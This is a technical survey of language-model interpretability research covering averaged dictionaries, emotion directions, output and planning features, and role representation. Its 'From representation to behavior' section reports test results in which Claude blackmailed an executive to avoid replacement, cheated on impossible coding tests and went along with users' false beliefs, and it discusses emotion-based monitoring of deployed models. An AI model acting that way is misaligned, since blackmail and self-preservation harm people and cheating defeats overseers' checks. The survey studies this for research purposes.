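In one example, an assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The features from an ordinary per-token dictionary covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none indicated that the answer was wrong.

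Der and colleagues compared the dictionaries on the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They also tested a nested version, which uses half of its features to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct single tokens.

| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens | Coverage | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 | 67.0% | 95.0% |
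| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 | 31.5% | 70.6% |

In the coverage test, a language model judge received a summary of a turn and two lists of features, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. The table gives the share of comparisons each dictionary won. In the identification test, the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the features. The per-token features do better on this test because they include distinctive details, such as rare words.

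The errors are relative to the size of the vectors, so a dictionary that always returned zero would score 1. The turn-averaged dictionary scores 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than returning zero, so it can't be used to find out what is in the vector at "Bob". The nested version handles both averages and tokens well, but its feature lists lost most of the coverage comparisons.

The coverage results depend a lot on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, the turn-averaged dictionary won only 49.1% of its comparisons, no better than chance. It still ranked first on a measure that didn't need a judge, but by a smaller margin.

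*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) applied the same idea to ordinary documents, split into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Its Mean-Chunk dictionary reconstructs the average vector of a chunk. Its Cross-Chunk dictionary predicts the average vector of the neighboring chunk, so training favors features that capture what the two chunks share, such as their subject. The Joint-Chunk dictionary does both.

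Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 random features from each dictionary for a stable meaning that didn't depend on particular words or punctuation. With Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% for a standard per-token dictionary. Cross-Chunk was best at matching paired chunks that shared few words. It ranked the right chunk among its top five candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token dictionary, which was of the type Bhalla and colleagues proposed.

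The largest difference was in detecting backtracking, where someone gives up one plan and tries another. After the researchers removed cue words like "wait", a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of such passages. Both per-token dictionaries detected less than 5%, so their backtracking features had apparently been responding to the words. A reader who took one of those features at "wait" as a sign that the speaker was changing plans would be wrong whenever the word appeared without a change of plan.

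A chunk-level dictionary makes questions about individual entities harder to answer, because it produces one list of features for at least 32 tokens and doesn't show which token a feature came from. Averaging also removes the separation by position that keeps "tall" with Alice and "calm" with Bob, so telling which of them is tall would require extra information, such as binding IDs or echo directions.

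Wang and colleagues also ran the model on each chunk separately, so their features come from vectors that contain no information from earlier chunks of the document. Their dictionaries may therefore lack features for information carried over from a previous passage.

Averaged dictionaries may still help with the bound reading if we use them alongside a per-token dictionary. If a feature at "Bob" closely matches one in the list for the whole passage, we have reason to suspect that the feature describes the passage. None of these papers includes a test of this comparison.

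### Whose emotion a direction represents

The most detailed evidence about speakers comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of its results are based on averaged directions rather than dictionary features.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "proud". They subtracted the average over the stories about all emotions as the baseline for each emotion's direction.

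The averages included every token from the 50th onward, whether or not it named the character who had the emotion. The researchers then removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. The main axis of variation among the resulting 171 directions separated positive from negative emotions, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.81.

A direction built this way might reflect the words common in emotional stories more than the emotions themselves. The researchers told the model not to name the emotion, but a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest still contains many words that often occur near "desperate".

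*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the same procedure with static word vectors, which assign each word the same list of numbers in every context. These vectors were also enough to identify emotions in stories on new topics that never named the emotion. Decoding emotions from such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than word associations. Tests that compare different positions in a text are more informative, because in those tests the words alone often predict the wrong result.

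#### The user's emotion and the Assistant's

The emotions of a user and a helpful assistant are often similar, which makes it hard to tell whose emotion a direction represents. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts where the two speakers' emotions should differ. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and in another, the user complains that the last answer was useless. The researchers measured the emotion directions at a period near the end of the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins.

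The correlation between the two positions was only 0.11. The "loving" direction was much stronger at the colon in all eight cases, including the one with the annoyed user. If the representation at the colon were simply a blend of the words before it, the emotions represented there should have been close to the user's.

The model then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. The emotions at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the emotions at the end of the user's message. If all three correlations came from the same data points, 0.59 would be about the highest value mathematically possible, so they probably come from somewhat different selections of tokens or emotions. The directions at the colon therefore mostly describe a reply that the model hasn't written yet, and in this respect they resemble output features.

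Directions on the user's tokens do not always describe the user. In another prompt, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In early layers, this made no clear difference to the "terrified" direction. In later layers, the direction was stronger at the higher dose, even on the user's tokens.

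Neither the user nor anyone else in the text is terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation as the model's assessment of the situation. The difference was largest at the colon, where the model would be preparing a worried reply. The activation on the user's tokens could be an early part of the same preparation, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Emotions can also carry over from earlier in the message. In two versions of a prompt about a wedding anniversary, the user says the marriage has lately been either hard or good, then describes the party in identical words. Early layers hardly distinguished the two descriptions. In late layers, "happy" was stronger for the good marriage, with the largest difference at "throwing" and a smaller one through the rest of the description.

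#### People mentioned again, and separate directions for two speakers

The bound reading does better when the text returns to someone whose emotion it has already stated. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts that state a different emotion for each of two people and then mention both again. At a word like "her", the emotion of the person it refers to was weak in early layers and became stronger in later ones, while the other person's emotion stayed weak.

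Both emotion words come before "her", so simply mixing the preceding words would have made both emotions active. The model must have used information about who felt what. However, these were simple texts with two people and explicit emotion words, and the researchers don't report how well this works with more people.

So where does the other person's emotion go? To find out, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion for each chosen at random, and computed four sets of averaged directions:

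| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's emotion** | present speaker | other speaker |
| **Assistant's emotion** | other speaker | present speaker |

The two "present speaker" sets were very similar to each other, and so were the two "other speaker" sets, but the directions for the present speaker were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker. So the model has one direction for "the person now speaking is angry" and a different one for "the person they are talking to is angry", and it uses the same two directions whoever is speaking. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names.

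This resembles the current-entity and prior-entity slots in Qwen3-32B. In both, the model seems to organize information by a role in the text, like "speaking now" or "described just before", rather than by a person's identity. The original directions from the stories are closer to those for the present speaker, so applying the story-based "angry" direction to the Assistant's turn will tend to miss the user's anger, even when the model still represents it there.

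However, the separation in meaning is imperfect, because the other-speaker directions also seem to include some information about how the present speaker might react. For example, an other-speaker direction for anger could partly represent the present speaker's response to an angry person.

#### The search for a lasting emotional state

People can stay sad while they talk about something cheerful. The researchers looked for a representation that would likewise encode a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion had no bearing on the current words.

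They generated new dialogues that first describe a character's emotion. The character then expresses it, hides it or talks about something else, for example by writing a story or discussing other people. They trained a linear probe to tell 15 emotions apart. On new examples of the same kinds of dialogue, it was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five conditions and 39% of the time in the fifth, where the character talked about a neutral topic. Chance is about 7%.

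The probe failed on ordinary documents despite these promising numbers. Its activations there were very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little recognizable emotional content. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Without the check on ordinary text, researchers could easily have concluded that the model keeps a permanent record of each character's mood.

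A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't find. The model might also work without one, because attention can retrieve a character's emotion from earlier tokens whenever it becomes relevant, as apparently happens at "her". In that case, the model may still have access to the information that Bob is sad even when the sadness direction is absent at a later mention of him.

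#### From representation to behavior

Sofroniew and colleagues also used steering to show that the directions affect the model's behavior. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI system at a company. It learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of the typical length of the activations raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect.

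In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. In one transcript with "desperate" added, the text showed no clear sign of emotion. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, and subtracting it made the model harsher.

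So the directions matter for the Assistant's behavior, but not every activation of them is an emotion of the Assistant. In a related blackmail transcript, activation of the "desperate" direction rises sharply when the model reads an email in which Kyle, the desperate character at that point, begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. Activation of the same direction is also high later, when the desperate character is the Assistant, which is planning the blackmail.

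This is a problem for monitoring deployed models for extreme emotions, one of the uses that Sofroniew and colleagues propose. An alarm for desperation could go off because the model has read a desperate email. Checking only the Assistant's turns would help, but those turns can also contain stories, quotations and descriptions of other people.

A similar question comes up when comparing the finished model with the base model, the version before its training as an assistant. At the colon before the reply, that training had strengthened directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakened others such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". Since the directions at the colon mostly predict the emotions in the coming reply, the more cautious interpretation is that the model was preparing more subdued answers, not that the training made Claude gloomy. For example, when a user called the model basically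 perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the finished model disagreed and said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

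## The words the model is about to produce

At the colon before an assistant's reply, emotion directions mostly predicted the reply the model was about to write. The same can happen at other tokens and with other features, because a language model predicts the next token at every position. Some of the features active at "Bob" may therefore be about the words that come after it.

### Why every position holds a prediction

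Training adjusts the model's weights to lower

loss = −log p(actual next token)

averaged over all positions, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. The probabilities come from scores, and a token's score measures how well the final vector at that position matches the token's output direction. (Together, these directions form a matrix called the unembedding.) To predict "tall" after "Bob is", the vector at "is" has to end up with a large component along the output direction for "tall".

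Any layer can contribute to this by writing to the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalization step, a feature with direction d and strength f directly adds

f · (u · d)

to the score of a token with output direction u. If u · d is 1 for "tall" and 0 for "short", a strength of 1.5 multiplies the odds of "tall" over "short" by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

A model may have one feature for the word "tall" when it is present in the text and another that makes the model write "tall" next. The second is an output feature, meaning that its main effect is to make certain next words more likely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using transcoder features from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it has active features for Texas, but also output features that the researchers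 call "say a capital" and "say Austin", even though the text doesn't mention Austin.

An output feature also represents only a prediction. At "Bob is", features for "tall", "calm" and "late" could all be active because each is a plausible next word. Someone who read them as attributes of Bob would mistake the model's predictions for facts from the text.

### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a way to separate features that describe the input from features that affect the output. The method starts with a vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, which passes a feature's direction through the model's last normalization step and compares the result with the output direction of every token. The 20 best matches form the feature's word list.

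The input score measures how well this list matches the words that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are in the word list

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," twice, once normally and once with the feature strongly boosted. For each run they compute

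P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the best-ranked token from the word list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the boost minus P without it. It is high if boosting the feature makes the model likely to write a word from the feature's own list.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has variants of "primary" at the top of its word list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues boosted it very strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school school school" and did not write "primary" until near the end. It continued as if the previous word had been "primary", which is how a feature for the current word should behave, so the bound reading suits this feature.

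The other feature, in layer 22, has variants of "hair" on its word list. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. With a moderate boost, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and with too strong a boost it repeated "hair". When this feature is active at a word, the model will probably produce "hair" soon, but the word itself need not refer to hair.

Across 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores tended to be high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. Features in between usually scored low on both, so the two scores leave much of the middle of the network unexplained.

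A few features score high on both, so "input feature" and "output feature" are roles that one feature can have at the same time. One feature in layer 18 is active on "contact" and, when boosted, makes the model write "lenses". At "contact", it describes the current word and predicts the next one. Other features link "mission" to "statement" and "have" to "been".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps to choose features for steering. When they kept only features with a score of at least 0.9, short steered texts contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 words from the feature's list, up from about 0.5. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score already measures whether the model produces words from the list.

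The benchmark AxBench is more independent. It rates whether a steered text contains the intended concept, reads well and follows the instructions. These are the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
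| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is true relative to the benchmark's published scores. The gain over their own measurement without the filter is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a feature's role without running the model on any text. Besides its direction in the dictionary (the decoder direction), each feature of a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction, which determines which vectors activate it. Liu and Deng compare both with other parts of the model in four ways:

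- They compare the encoder direction with the stored code (the embedding) of each token, to find the input tokens that activate the feature.
- They compare the decoder direction with each token's output direction. This is the vocabulary projection again.
- They pass the decoder direction through the next layer's query weights, to see how the feature changes what its position attends to.
- They pass it through the next layer's key weights, to see how the feature changes the attention its position receives from later ones.

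The study counts a feature as having a clear meaning in terms of tokens if its ten best-matching tokens are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In the current version, on average, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B meet these criteria on the output side.

The exact shares depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. But the pattern across layers stayed nearly the same with much looser or stricter cutoffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that passes on the output side rises from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. The share that passes on the input side starts high and is negligible after the first third of the model.

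In the Gemma models, the output-side share is high in both the early and the late layers. Gemma uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output directions, and in its dictionaries a feature's encoder and decoder directions are usually similar. A feature that recognizes "primary" will therefore tend to have that word at the top of its vocabulary projection too, so the high share in the early layers doesn't show that they are full of predictions. The "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues tested has this profile, and boosting it had almost no effect on whether the model wrote "primary" next.

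So the quarter of features that pass in Gemma probably includes many that recognize the current word and don't predict the next one. The count also leaves out some features that clearly affect the output, because a feature that promotes many differently spelled words, such as the names of vacation spots, would fail the spelling test.

Liu and Deng checked their projections by removing features while the model ran on real text. They paired each feature that had passed with one that had not, matched for size and active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing the other feature did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for features that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. These figures give the size of the change but not its sign, so they show that the features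 affect the token's score but do not, on their own, show that the features promote it.

The other two comparisons matter for features that don't correspond to any clear set of tokens. In median terms, removing features selected using the query weights changed where their position attended at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. Such a feature at "Bob" may help find information elsewhere in the text, in which case neither "describes Bob" nor "predicts the next word" would describe it well.

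### Why labels from activating text miss the output

The usual labelling procedure uses only texts that activate a feature. This works for the "primary" feature, but for an output feature the highlighted tokens come *before* the predicted word, and they may have a topic in common.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mostly on text about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when boosted. Both behaviours make sense because the feature helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A labeller who saw only the text where the feature is active would sensibly call it something like "business competition". With only that label, a reader who saw the feature active at a company's name would learn that the company has competitors,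 but not that the model might be about to write "war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on activating texts, the vocabulary projection, and a method called TokenChange, which boosts the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. To test how well a label described the feature's effect on output, they gave a language model judge the label and three sets of texts, each produced by boosting a different feature, and asked which set matched the label. To test how well it described the inputs that activate the feature, they had another model write sentences that should or shouldn't activate it.

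Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall. For Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

A vocabulary projection takes much less compute than TokenChange because it needs only one matrix multiplication. But it shows only which tokens a feature's direction resembles, not what happens when the feature is active. If the feature is in an early layer, dozens of later layers transform its direction before anything reaches the output, and the projection skips all of them. This makes the projection unreliable for early features even when the word list looks sensible, as it does for "primary".

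An automated system can also test both sides and revise its labels. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), in which a language model writes three descriptions of a feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. The system then tests the descriptions and can revise any that fail, for up to ten rounds. It measures the feature's effect on the output by changing the feature's strength in texts where the feature is naturally active.

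On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's input descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, another automated labelling agent. The input score measures how well a description predicts which texts activate the feature and which similar texts don't. DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. Part of the gap in output scores is probably because DAFI, unlike TokenChange, can revise its description in response to the score.

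Liu and colleagues then looked at 215 features for which both descriptions had passed their tests, and asked how the two were related:

| Relation | Share | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

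So for about 71% of these features, a label that correctly describes the input would not correctly describe the output. The sample leaves out 35 features whose descriptions failed, and deciding whether two concepts are the same or only connected is partly a matter of judgment. Still, the mismatch seems far too common to treat as an exception. If the tourism feature is active at "Bob", Bob may be a tourist, or the model may be about to name a destination, or both.

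DAFI's results also raise some doubt about the output score of Arad and colleagues. On AxBench with Gemma 2 2B, selecting features with DAFI gave results 30.5% better than selecting them by output score, but only 23.2% better than using all features. This implies that selecting by output score was slightly worse here than not selecting. This test used a smaller model than the earlier one.

The main drawback of DAFI is that it uses roughly 760,000 language model tokens per feature. Labelling 100 features active at a single word would take about 76 million tokens, so the method is suited to checking a handful of important features rather than labelling a whole dictionary.

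### Words further ahead

A feature can also concern a word that comes later than the next one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this with transcoder features in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts ends with "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" and not "a" before the noun. At "is", the 14-billion-parameter model already has an active feature for "accountant".

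Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" where it had correctly done so before. Multiplying them by five made it more likely to choose "an" where it had wrongly failed to. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and which the models tend to choose anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the features while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect on the next token's score. This effect was much smaller, so much of the influence of "accountant" on "an" passes through other features. A vocabulary projection of the "accountant" feature would not show this indirect influence, because it shows only direct effects.

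#### The rhyme at the line break

The best-known case of a feature for a later word comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output, showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

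Several experiments support the idea that the model uses these features to plan the line:

- The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- When they suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit "habit". The "rabbit" features had been supporting comparisons such as "like a", which lead naturally to an animal.
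- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. The model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

In one of the paper's examples of success, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare". The feature may represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. In the other poems, either the dictionary lacked features for the planned word or the model didn't plan one.

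The bound reading clearly fails here, because a line break does not refer to an entity and the text contains a carrot but no rabbit. A label made from the text that activates a feature would not reveal this. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it was active as a planned word, but it is generally active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelled, so its label would be "green". Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that their planning features looked like ordinary features for the planned word.

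A fixed input or output score is also limited because the same "green" feature describes the text at one position and a future word at another, so the reader has to consider the position as well as the feature. If the word hasn't occurred yet, the feature could plausibly represent a planned word. If the poem has already mentioned a rabbit, a "rabbit" feature at the line break could reflect the earlier mention, a plan or both.

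#### Whether other models plan the same way

Three groups looked for similar plans in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, relied mainly on averaged directions but also examined individual sparse autoencoder features. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to read the coming rhyme, then replaced activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, steered with transcoder features and also replaced activations.

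| Model | Evidence at the line break | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Autoencoder features | A feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active; steering gave the intended rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts | Maar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoencoder feature | A similar feature is not active there | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Probe and replaced activations | The rhyme is readable; replacement produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of lines | Ma and Rui |
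| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Probe and replaced activations | The rhyme is readable; replacement had almost no effect | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder features and replaced activations | Neither method redirected the rhyme | Jacopin |

The feature in Gemma 2 9B is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, where there is no rhyme left to plan. This is good evidence that the feature's activity isn't just left over from the last word. The steering result is more limited because it comes from a single opening line.

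In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but the models seem to take it from the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyming word. Similarly, Qwen3-32B took Alice's height from her own tokens, not from Bob's.

Jacopin's experiments show how the choice of features can affect the result. He used vocabulary projection to find features whose decoder directions match rhyming words. When he suppressed the original rhyme and added one of these features at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the new word became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match. The features made the model write a word immediately, so this way of choosing them might have missed a plan that the model represented differently.

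In every layer, Jacopin replaced the whole vector at the line break with the one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that is within chance. So in this small model, the line break doesn't seem to determine the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen got an intermediate result for Qwen-3. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it didn't fit the new rhyme any better than the old words had. The models had selected a sound in advance but did little to build the line around it. Planning increased with model size in their tests, so we may not be able to infer much about today's largest models from results on models this small.

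Poems and articles also require more foresight than most text. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary documents, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, and an average over many texts can hide occasional plans. Still, for a "tall" feature at "Bob" in an ordinary story, it makes sense to check first whether the feature predicts one of the next few words, and to suspect a longer plan when something like a rhyme or a fixed ending requires one.

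## Who did what to whom: roles missing from a list of active concepts

Suppose a model reads "The model plans to deceive the user." An ideal list of the concepts active at the final period would contain "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". The list for "The user plans to deceive the model" would be the same, although only the first sentence should worry someone monitoring the model.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, November 2026) uses this pair to show that such a list leaves out each entity's role. One entity deceives (the agent) and the other is the target (the patient). Identifying these roles is harder than working out whether "tall" belongs to Alice or Bob, because both entities belong to the same event, so knowing which concepts go together doesn't settle who does what.

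In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He considers sparse autoencoders better suited to finding concepts than propositions, which are whole claims that can be true or false. A dictionary might have features for a few propositions, but it couldn't have a feature for every one.

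### The Jacobian lens

The most direct test of whether a list of concepts includes roles uses the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) to find the concepts a model is in a position to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token, next or later in the text.

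The calculation starts with derivatives, which measure how a small change to a vector in layer ℓ affects the vectors in the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector at position t in layer ℓ. The average runs over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onward. The lens vector for a token with output direction u is then

v = J_ℓᵀ u

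The Jacobian lens would be the same as the vocabulary projection if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. Unlike that projection, it accounts for the average effect of later layers, but Gurnee and colleagues found its results mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model.

To get a list of active concepts, they approximate the vector at a position by a sum of a few lens vectors:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25

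They call this sum the J-space component of h. The formula looks like that of a sparse dictionary, but the directions come from the model's own vocabulary, so each one has a word as its label and nobody has to train a dictionary. But the lens has no single direction for a concept without a one-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection".

The J-space component is also small, never accounting for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, compared with at least 65% for the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues. But it strongly affects what the model can report. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the item's representation for that of another item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the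 J-space components, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest, which held about 93% of the variance.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats concepts as a flat collection. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we know these concepts are present but not how they are connected. The researchers think it plausible that the model has further structure, such as roles, that the lens cannot show.

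### Looking for roles with the lens

Dawlah and colleagues tested this on three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last of these had been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each model read 2,400 sentences in groups of four. After every sentence, it had to complete "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The". This is one group, with the log-odds of the answer "doctor" over "lawyer":

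| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The doctor appears first once in each role, so word order alone doesn't identify the role. The main experiments used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and several sentence constructions.

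Dawlah and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the role from the vector at the end of the sentence, taken about three-quarters of the way through the model. They did the same for the vector's J-space component, made up of at most 16 lens vectors, and for the rest of the vector. As a control, they also probed a random 16-dimensional subspace, since any small part of a vector will contain less information than the whole. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

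| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Vector without J-space component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

A probe can read the role almost perfectly from the full vector, and removing the J-space component barely changes this. From the J-space component alone, the probe does only slightly better than chance. Nonlinear probes do not help.

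I wouldn't read much into the small gap between the last two rows.

The comparison between the random subspace and the J-space component isn't quite even, because the random subspace is the same for every sentence while the J-space component draws on different lens vectors each time. (The J-space is not a fixed subspace, which confused early readers and which a comment on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* tried to clarify.) The gap of about 0.4 between the J-space component and the full vector is much harder to dismiss.

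#### Steering and ablation

A model could still use the J-space for roles in a way that a probe misses, so Dawlah and colleagues also changed the activations. For each noun, they computed the direction that most raises its score as the answer relative to the other noun. Adding this direction at the noun's token in Gemma-3-12B raised the log-odds by 0.94, and subtracting it lowered them by 0.99. A random direction had almost no effect.

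If the direction encoded the noun's role, pushing along it should also have narrowed the gap in log-odds between sentences where the noun is the agent and sentences where it is the patient. It narrowed the gap no more than the controls did. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the change in the gap was 0.83 to 1.01 times the change from pushing along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence.

This null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers chose the direction for its effect on the answer, averaged over both roles, so it is close to an output feature for "doctor". Their formula also doesn't confine the direction to the J-space. A second method, which subtracts the average activation for patients from the average for agents, targets the role more directly. But the direction it gives at the end of the sentence varied too much with the choice of examples to pass their stability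 check.

A check on the editing method failed too. Swapping the lens coordinates of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the model more likely to name the other noun, but the probability rose by at most 0.0048, and the researchers had required 0.05. Gurnee and colleagues had made such swaps work by applying them at all token positions. Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer, which may be why their swaps were too weak. They accept that the steering result could mean either that the direction is irrelevant to roles or that the edit was too weak to have an effect.

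The ablation had a clearer effect. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions and measured how much this hurt the model's answers about roles, beyond any damage to a simpler task of recalling which participant matched a professional cue:

deficit = (share of the role margin lost) − (share of the recall margin lost)

The margin is the average log-odds in favor of the right answer. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, ablation at the noun's token produced a deficit of 0.275, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace, and lowered accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Ablation at the end of the sentence had no effect.

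Gemma-3-27B-IT seems to need something in the J-space to keep track of roles, even though a probe can hardly read the role there. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. Gemma-3-12B had a deficit of 0.273 at the noun's token, but the researchers set this result aside as the recall task did not meet their conditions for a fair comparison, so it is inconclusive rather than negative. Gemma-3-27B-IT is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and the only instruction-tuned model of the three, so the study can't show which difference matters.

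#### Two reasons for caution

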